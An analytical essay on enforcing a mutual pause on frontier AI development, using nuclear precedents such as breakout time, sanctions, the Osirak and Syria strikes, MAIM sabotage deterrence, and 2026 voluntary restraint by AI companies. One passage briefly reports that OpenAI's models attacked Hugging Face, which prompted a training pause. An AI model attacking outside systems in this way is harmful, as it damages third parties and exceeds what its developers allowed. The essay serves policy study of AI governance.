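Withdrawing a payment, like any other penalty, deters cheating only if it comes before the violator has what it wanted. If suspicion, proof, decision and response take t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ months, and the violator's breakout time is B months, the response is in time only when

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < B.

Better inspection can shorten the first two steps. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern. But the decision can take much longer. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors visited it the following February. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement until September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, 52 months after the revelation. Iran was still learning to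 run its centrifuges, so the delay did less harm than it might have.

Governments sometimes keep quiet even about violations they can prove. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicizing violations can weaken the nuclear order, because states learn how many others are cheating and how much they have to fear from the cheaters. Enforcers who understand this reveal violations selectively.

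The 2015 Iran deal included a mechanism for speeding up the decision, known as snapback. If a participant accused Iran of serious violations, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections. An AI agreement could also let a response go ahead unless the parties voted to stop it. Since some alarms will be false, the first automatic response should be easy to reverse, such as switching off the suspect data center.

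### Breakout time for a bomb and for an AI model

In Iran's case, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the work of building the bomb itself. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium with about 5,060 centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.9 units a year. At that rate Iran would have needed about 13 months, close to the year that American officials were aiming for. After the deal broke down, Iran installed better centrifuges and accumulated uranium already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. By July 2024 the US secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

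An AI developer's breakout time depends on similar quantities. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and the stored weights of a model just below the limit correspond to partly enriched uranium. Better training methods reduce the work itself, which has no close nuclear parallel. Let C be the compute needed to train a forbidden model from nothing with widely known methods, and a the number of times the party's own methods reduce that amount. Let w be the share of the remaining work that its stored weights save, and N the number of its chips, each completing 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The breakout time in days is then

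B = (1 − w)C / (a × N × 3.5 × 10¹⁹).

The table shows the result for a forbidden model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Chips | Known methods, no stored weights | Methods three times better | Better methods, and weights that save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 years | 2.6 years | 95 days |
| 100,000 | 286 days | 95 days | 10 days |
| 1 million | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day |

These times leave out failed runs and preparation, so a real project would take longer. Still, they show how little work a party might have left. An agreement can't take back known methods or copied weights, so it can lengthen breakout time mainly by reducing the number of usable chips.

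A government can also break out openly, by expelling inspectors and taking over its declared chips. About 1.2 million H100s, a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI data centers, could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 24 days. Declared chips are therefore safe only if restarting them would be slow, for example because inspectors have removed and stored essential parts.

Breakout time may also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause during which compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts six months behind and cheats at once needs 12 months to overtake the halted leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. A system that takes ten months to find violations would catch this follower in time at the start of the pause but not a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries had not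 changed. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start.

The same model gives a date after which the agreement stops being worthwhile. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. With payoffs invented for illustration, the cost of monitoring exceeds what they are willing to pay after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. The exact dates depend on the invented payoffs, but there should be some such limit wherever computing capacity keeps growing during a pause.

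Deterring a violation also takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive in the model. A government that cheated anyway, through recklessness or miscalculation, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. If one success could be catastrophic for everyone, enough monitoring to deter cheating is not enough.

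### Leaving lawfully

A party that can leave a treaty may not need to cheat. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw when it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. The member itself judges whether its reasons are good enough.

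North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. The treaty's members never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and 45 months after the withdrawal.

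The NPT lets members leave on three months' notice, which is too short for other governments to organize a response, and a departing member keeps the equipment and expertise it acquired as a member. An AI agreement could avoid both weaknesses. Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets useful for superintelligence. If it raced for superintelligence after leaving, it would still be subject to the coalition's "protective actions", which start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

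The MIRI rule depends on cooperation from a government that has just decided to leave. North Korea refused to wait even three months, so a country in a hurry is unlikely to spend a year dismantling its data centers. Locks already built into the chips might help, but they could also hold back the country that keeps to the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how large a lead the first defector would gain. If every chip enforces the rules by itself, a country that has secretly learned to disable its locks can start racing while its rival is still learning to do the same. An agreement that relies on verification instead probably gives the defector a smaller lead. If negotiators use locks, they need a way to unlock the injured party's chips quickly once a violation has been proved.

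### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Sanctions have a poor record against countries that are already building a bomb. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), found that American sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases once a program had started. The failures include Pakistan and North Korea.

Counting only those cases understates the effect of sanctions, because the threat also stops some countries from starting bomb programs. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the American threat credible. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the threat then deterred governments that depended heavily on the United States, and that only isolated, inward-looking regimes went ahead. Those were the regimes least likely to give in. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*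 reports that nearly a dozen countries started bomb programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since.

Suppose 30 governments want a nuclear bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 20 of them. The other ten start weapons programs, and sanctions stop one. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10%, though the policy has stopped 21 of the 30 governments.

The exceptions fit this explanation. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before the American laws, so they had not expected the penalties that later made them stop. Iraq and Iran faced broader international sanctions than they had expected, and Iran's retreat was only temporary. But other policies changed around the same time as the American laws. One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points to the new suppliers' club. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, suspects that some of the effect may be due to the NPT, though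 Miller found a similar pattern when he accounted for treaty membership.

Threatening sanctions over AI development would probably work best against countries that depend on the United States, China or both, and that have not yet started a forbidden project. The threat would be much weaker between the United States and China themselves. Each could hurt the other's economy, but only by seriously damaging its own, and sanctions take months or years to have an effect. A government that needed ten days to finish a training run could complete it before then.

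Penalties also have to end when the violation does. CNAS (2019) points out that Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 war, but crippling sanctions stayed in place. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. An AI agreement should therefore state in advance both the penalty for a violation and the evidence required to lift it.

### Whether attacks delay or harden a program

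In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the attack count it as a success because Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material under French and IAEA supervision, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret effort. One former Iraqi nuclear scientist later said that the program grew from 400 people to 7,000. It turned to uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide, and inspectors discovered the extent of its progress in 1991.

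Israel's strike on Syria is the best case for using force. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria had built it with North Korean help and had little ability to replace it. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for years, so the Syrian government could deny that it had lost anything and was under less pressure to retaliate. Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011.

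Iran had far more expertise and made its own centrifuges. The attacks of June 2025 left about 440 kg of its 60% enriched uranium unaccounted for, containing roughly ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235. Israel and the United States attacked again in 2026, and in November Perry World House judged that their efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into negotiating an end to the program had so far not succeeded. An attack can therefore lengthen a country's breakout time but leave everyone else less sure how long it is.

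Force seems to cause the longest delay when the target can't rebuild without foreign help. Data centers in most countries depend on imported chips, so an attack combined with a cutoff of new chips could set an AI project back for years. An attack without the cutoff would achieve less. Destroying half of a violator's chips only doubles its breakout time, and its weights and methods would probably survive.

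None of these three countries had nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. An attack on a Chinese or American data center today would be an attack on a nuclear power.

### Denying chips

Export controls limit what a country can do even if it doesn't fear punishment. They keep N small in the breakout formula. An agreement between the United States and China would need similar controls on outsiders, because Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to reach the frontier in a couple of years without global enforcement. The MIRI team would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that firms there could not profit by undercutting firms that comply.

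Buyers can get around export controls by renting access to chips, as Chinese laboratories have done with Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to such remote access. Withholding rented computing power is an easier penalty to use than withholding chips, because the supplier can cut off access in a day and restore it just as fast.

The present controls would not enforce a mutual agreement very well, though. China faces them whether or not it limits its own AI development, so they give it no reason to limit that development. To turn them into an incentive, the United States would have to promise to ease them if China complied and hold back further restrictions to impose if it defected.

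Protecting the leader's methods may delay a follower more than restricting its hardware. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its 12-month catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's knowledge adds 2.9 months. The model assumes that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's knowledge, but nobody has measured this share. If the true share is smaller, restricting hardware matters more.

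### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Some strategists think rival powers will restrain each other even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger them. States therefore have reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build one before it succeeds, first by covertly degrading training runs and in the extreme by bombing data centers. If every government expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance.

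The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM relies on acting first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say that it needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. To make MAIM safer, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on a ladder of responses, open data centers to some outside scrutiny and build them far from cities.

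Critics first ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. For MAIM, Hendrycks proposes, for example, drawing the line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this comes very late, when the project may be close to success, and that developers approach it gradually. If AI does slightly more of the research each month, no particular month justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

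That reply works for large, sudden provocations but less well for gradual ones. A government that takes a small step and faces no response learns that the step was safe and can take another.

A government also has to see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a country might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch chips closely and miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a capable model that had cost much less than American ones. Development spread across many laboratories is even harder to follow. A rival may also see spying as an attempt to steal the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but argue that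 any race to superintelligence has this problem and that their transparency proposals would reduce it.

Even an attacker with good information may cause only a delay. Developers can restore a damaged training run from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two sets of tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are very vulnerable today because they need enormous, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, their security is lax, and a powerful state could block their supply of chips for months or years.

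A further difficulty, raised by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND and quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a government and a failed attempt wastes equipment worth 5. Trying is then worthwhile whenever the chance of getting past the sabotage is above about 5%. To deter such a government, a rival would have to stop nearly every attempt or threaten damage well beyond the project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even if the race continues, because the racing state has to divert money into protecting itself and has reason to avoid the riskiest methods.

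Threats that extend beyond the project risk war. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists possible steps ranging from cyberattacks to assassinations, missile strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would disable electronics across a continent. States already tolerate some cyberattacks on one another, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that even sabotage has mostly occurred in wartime. It also points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a secret, heavily defended race would be more dangerous than an open threat.

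Delaney puts the chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it at 70%, the chance that it would then attack at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. The estimates are personal judgments, but the breakdown shows that the slowdown depends on all three events happening.

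MAIM looks like a weak substitute for an agreement but a more useful way to enforce one. A treaty with a compute cap and inspected data centers would supply the clear trigger and the visibility that the threat lacks on its own. MIRI suggests setting the trigger much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead governments to accept verification. However, *Against Racing to AGI* predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to disable.

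### When the violator may be beyond punishment

A country that gets nuclear weapons becomes much harder to invade, but other countries can still sanction it, and those with nuclear weapons can still deter it. North Korea, for example, has been under heavy sanctions since 2006. An AI defector might gain a lead so large that nobody could punish it afterward. In the payoff model, that possibility sharply shortened the tolerable detection lag.

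There are reasons to doubt that a lead would be so decisive. Delaney points out that nuclear forces can be cut off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads able to launch. An early superintelligence might therefore not protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. A lead may also fade. In one run of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. Once ahead, the follower can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research is slow, so the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting. These arguments are reassuring about a lead of a few months between closely matched powers, but less so if progress becomes very fast.

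The defector might also lose control of its system and suffer along with everyone else. This should make cheating less attractive to governments that believe in the danger, but it won't deter those that don't, and they are the most likely to cheat.

The same danger weakens the obvious response, which is to start racing too. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own within three weeks, and each could then deter the other. A second AI project might restore the balance of power, but it would also raise the chance of disaster. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out when an injured country would restart. In its main example, the country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control if both sides race. Catastrophe has a 20% chance if only the violator races and a 40% chance if both do. With a 0.6 chance of avoiding catastrophe,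 restarting recovers control worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. The country loses 0.6 to development and 0.2 to added risk to survival, so it restarts. If the chance of catastrophe with both racing were 60%, the country would recover only 0.8 and lose 1.0. It would do better to let the violator race alone, so the threat to restart would not deter a violator that knew this.

Safety research during the pause can make the threat to resume racing credible again by making a later race less deadly. With the model's simulated risks, which include an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race without any pause, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of pause. The beginning may therefore be the most dangerous period for such an agreement. Until the threat is credible, the parties need responses that reduce the danger, such as cutting power to the violator's data centers or its access to rented chips.

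Another approach is to make a successful violation less valuable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whichever side gets them first. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack in panic, and the rival would gain less by cheating. But these defenses are designed for weapons under a government's control and would offer much less protection against an AI system that no one controls.

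## Beginning before there is a treaty

AI developers don't yet have a mutual-restraint agreement to enforce. A government or company can still hold back on its own, and in 2026 several AI companies said they would. A voluntary step can show rivals that a party is serious, give everyone practice with procedures such as outside inspection, and encourage others to do the same. But it doesn't oblige others to follow, and the party that took it can reverse it at any time.

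### What a party can gain by going first

In the payoff table with a shared danger d, a party that goes first loses 1 a month until its rival responds. If the rival matches the step, each party gets 3 a month instead of 1 − d, a gain of 2 + d.

With d = 3 and δ = 0.97, mutual restraint from the second month onward is worth about 162 more than continued racing. A one-month trial is then worthwhile even if the chance that the other party responds with lasting restraint is only 1%. But this overstates the case for a trial, because in the table both parties start each month level, while in a real race a party that waited starts the next month further behind.

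The rival also has to believe the restraint is sincere. At d = 3, it needs to be at least 50% confident that the other party will refrain. Suppose it starts at 30%, then sees the other party take a step that a sincere party would take 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. Its confidence should rise to about 63%, which is enough. If an insincere party would take the same step 70% of the time, because it requires little sacrifice or makes good publicity, confidence should rise only to about 33%. A step is therefore persuasive only if a party that planned to race would probably have to give up too much to take it.

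### Physicists who withheld their results

In February 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached the United States, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues abroad not to publish certain results about fission. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, and Szilard feared that Germany would learn from scientific journals whether this happened. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, soon found that each fission released about two neutrons. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay publication.

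Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had already reported that fission released neutrons, and it declined to hold back its estimate of the number. The Americans then published as well. The French estimate appeared in April, and within days two groups of German scientists wrote to their government about the possible uses of uranium.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. The Columbia physicists had found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists understood the problem of impurities and the army may have thought purer graphite too expensive.

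American physicists also set up a committee that year to review papers on uranium before journals printed them. Although it had no legal power, authors and editors cooperated. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The 1939 attempt failed because one capable team refused. The 1940 attempt worked partly because the war had given most of the remaining scientists a common enemy and a few journals could enforce the rule. The 1940 attempt is a better precedent for withholding AI training methods than for pausing AI development, since Szilard wanted to keep a rival from learning how to build a bomb and then helped the United States build one.

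### The nuclear testing moratorium

In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. They went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn and continued until early November. All three countries then stopped testing for nearly 34 months, without a treaty or inspectors.

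Each country gave up less by stopping than it might have, because each had just completed a series of tests and needed time to study the results. Each also decided for itself what the moratorium covered. American weapons scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

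At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on September 1 and conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It had clearly been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

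The moratorium gave negotiators almost three years to work on the verification problems that the 1963 treaty eventually avoided, but it also gave an advantage to the country that prepared to resume testing. Similarly, an AI company that delayed a training run could keep collecting data, improving its methods and installing chips, and then resume faster than a rival that had used the time for safety research.

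### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced them eight days later. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. By mid-1992 Russia had brought home the Soviet tactical weapons stationed in other republics.

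This worked quickly because neither government gave up much that it still wanted. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost its purpose. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush was more worried about who might get hold of Soviet warheads than about an attack. The United States would probably have been better off withdrawing its weapons even if Gorbachev had done nothing.

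The promises were not legally binding, and nobody could inspect the results. American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises. They estimate that it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 American ones. In 2023 Russia announced that it would station some in Belarus. Reciprocal steps can be much faster than a treaty, but they leave no agreed way to settle a dispute about compliance.

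### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had held back on its own before. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had delayed the release of Claude, its first AI model, by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on the market, and the commercial race began despite Anthropic's delay.

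Anthropic gave up nothing by proposing a conditional pause in June 2026, since the pause would begin only if rivals stopped too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused them of seeking favorable regulation, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The statement showed Washington that many of the people doing the work favored slowing it, but it didn't commit any company to anything.

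OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer and added security controls after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of a *Fortune* newsletter. The pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI didn't ask rivals to pause too.

Amodei published the first pacing essay on September 12. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Their commitments were narrower than what they agreed with. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not others did the same. Huamani and Chan report that Altman promised the same access and said AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". They list no specific promise from Musk.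 Outsiders can't check Altman's statement about speed, because they can't see how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

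On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
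- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that OpenAI announced many new products the same day.

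Anthropic's November 30 announcement was the first of these steps to restrict speed directly. The company adopted its 14-day waiting period and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

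*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was unsatisfied in January. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the software that detects misuse, which delayed some launches. Dozens of technical employees had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

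The table compares these steps by their cost, who could check them and what followed.

| Step | What the companies gave up | Who could check | Who matched it | Releases afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June proposal for a pause | Nothing unless rivals also stopped | Nobody, since no inspection system existed | No developer stopped | Anthropic released new models within days |
| July statement by employees | Nothing | Anyone could see who had signed | Staff of several developers signed | It set no limit on releases |
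| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of training | Mainly OpenAI itself | It was not an invitation | New products followed by late September |
| September 12 statements | Some secrecy, toward evaluators | Evaluators, depending on their access | OpenAI promised evaluators too | No general slowdown was visible |
| White House accord | The cost of controls and audits | Auditors and boards | All six companies signed | OpenAI launched products the same day |
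| 14-day wait | Two weeks of capabilities research with each new model | Evaluators and employees | OpenAI echoed the call for rules | Too early to tell |
| Training delay | At least six weeks before pretraining | Evaluators and employees | OpenAI echoed the call for rules | Anthropic's next model will come later |

Companies matched one another more readily on evaluation than on slowing down. Within hours of Anthropic's September promise, OpenAI made a similar one, although its first agreements with evaluators offered less access. By the end of the month, six companies had endorsed outside audits. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI responded to the November steps by joining the call for guardrails. That is a much smaller step than adopting a waiting period.

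There was no sign of a wider slowdown. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Amodei expects good practices to spread through competition for staff, as part of what the second essay calls a "Race to the Top". New recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. This competition could explain the spread of evaluators, because a company can hire them without falling behind. It is less likely to make companies slow down, because many talented researchers may dislike a slower pace. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefits don't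 justify this acceleration, since Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate and the company could encourage good practices from second place.

### Whether the November steps are too small

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, and nothing happens during each wait, the waits add up to 84 days.

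Computer models that let research continue during a wait give lower estimates, such as Gould and Bostock's 37 days. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback.

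Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if the delay sets a company's researchers back only a few days, because a company whose next product comes out six weeks late can still lose customers. The delay could therefore be a fairly costly signal to rivals while doing almost nothing to reduce the danger.

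It is also hard to say how much Anthropic gave up to send the signal. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a large loss. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A company could provide a better safeguard by giving its evaluators its training schedule in advance, so that they could confirm that it had moved a date.

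Critics who accept that small steps are sincere still disagree about whether the company should go further alone. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever competitors do, and supports the position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone looks unwise.

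Suppose an industry-wide slowdown would raise the chance to 95%. Stopping alone would then be worthwhile only if it had at least a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. A smaller step can be worthwhile with a much lower chance of success, because the developer gives up less if nobody follows. The weakness of this defense is that every developer can believe it is the most careful. If OpenAI's leaders hold the same two estimates with the companies swapped, both companies will race, each believing it is reducing the danger.

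The defense also assumes that a company has a lead worth keeping. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) writes that Anthropic may plan to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to pause for safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. A company with so short a lead would have to rely on other companies stopping when it did.

The best reason to welcome the 14-day wait, though it is short, is Lifland's point that it lets companies practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models advance the frontier, which research improves capabilities, and how to keep employees from using the wrong model. A law requiring a longer wait would have to settle the same questions. Publishing its decisions and the cases it found difficult would make Anthropic's experiment useful even if no rival copied it.

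### Whether restraint helps China

Other critics worry that companies would give up too much. Critics of the July statement feared that China would use any slowdown to catch up, and Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

This is a weak objection to the steps taken so far. A 14-day wait would use up roughly 8–15% of that lead if it delays advanced AI by about four weeks and Chinese developers keep up their pace. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of three and a half to five months, which could use up anywhere from under a third of the lead to most of it. The voluntary steps are therefore tolerable to people worried about China because they are small, which is also why they trouble Häggström. Any restraint large enough to satisfy him would need either China's participation or a way to slow its developers.

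Amodei proposes to slow China's AI development with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chip controls might protect the American lead, but they partly undercut the signal that American restraint sends to Beijing. A Chinese official who saw an American company wait 14 days while its chief executive lobbied for stricter export controls would have little reason to think the United States was offering to stop racing.

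Anthropic's closest competitors are American. If CA23's estimate of Anthropic's lead is right, a four-week delay could use up all of it, and another American company would overtake Anthropic long before a Chinese one did.

### A cartel of leaders and the antitrust problem

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone's technology should advance. Huamani and Chan quote his view that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Trent likewise calls Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from competition.

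The objection is weak against unilateral steps, because a company that delays its own model risks losing customers to competitors such as Cohere. The objection is much stronger against an agreement, because companies that all slow down together can save on research without losing customers to one another. They could do this while sincerely believing in the danger, so their sincerity doesn't answer the objection.

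American law is similar. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts normally condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. Safety is a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to dangerous construction. The court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for an exception.

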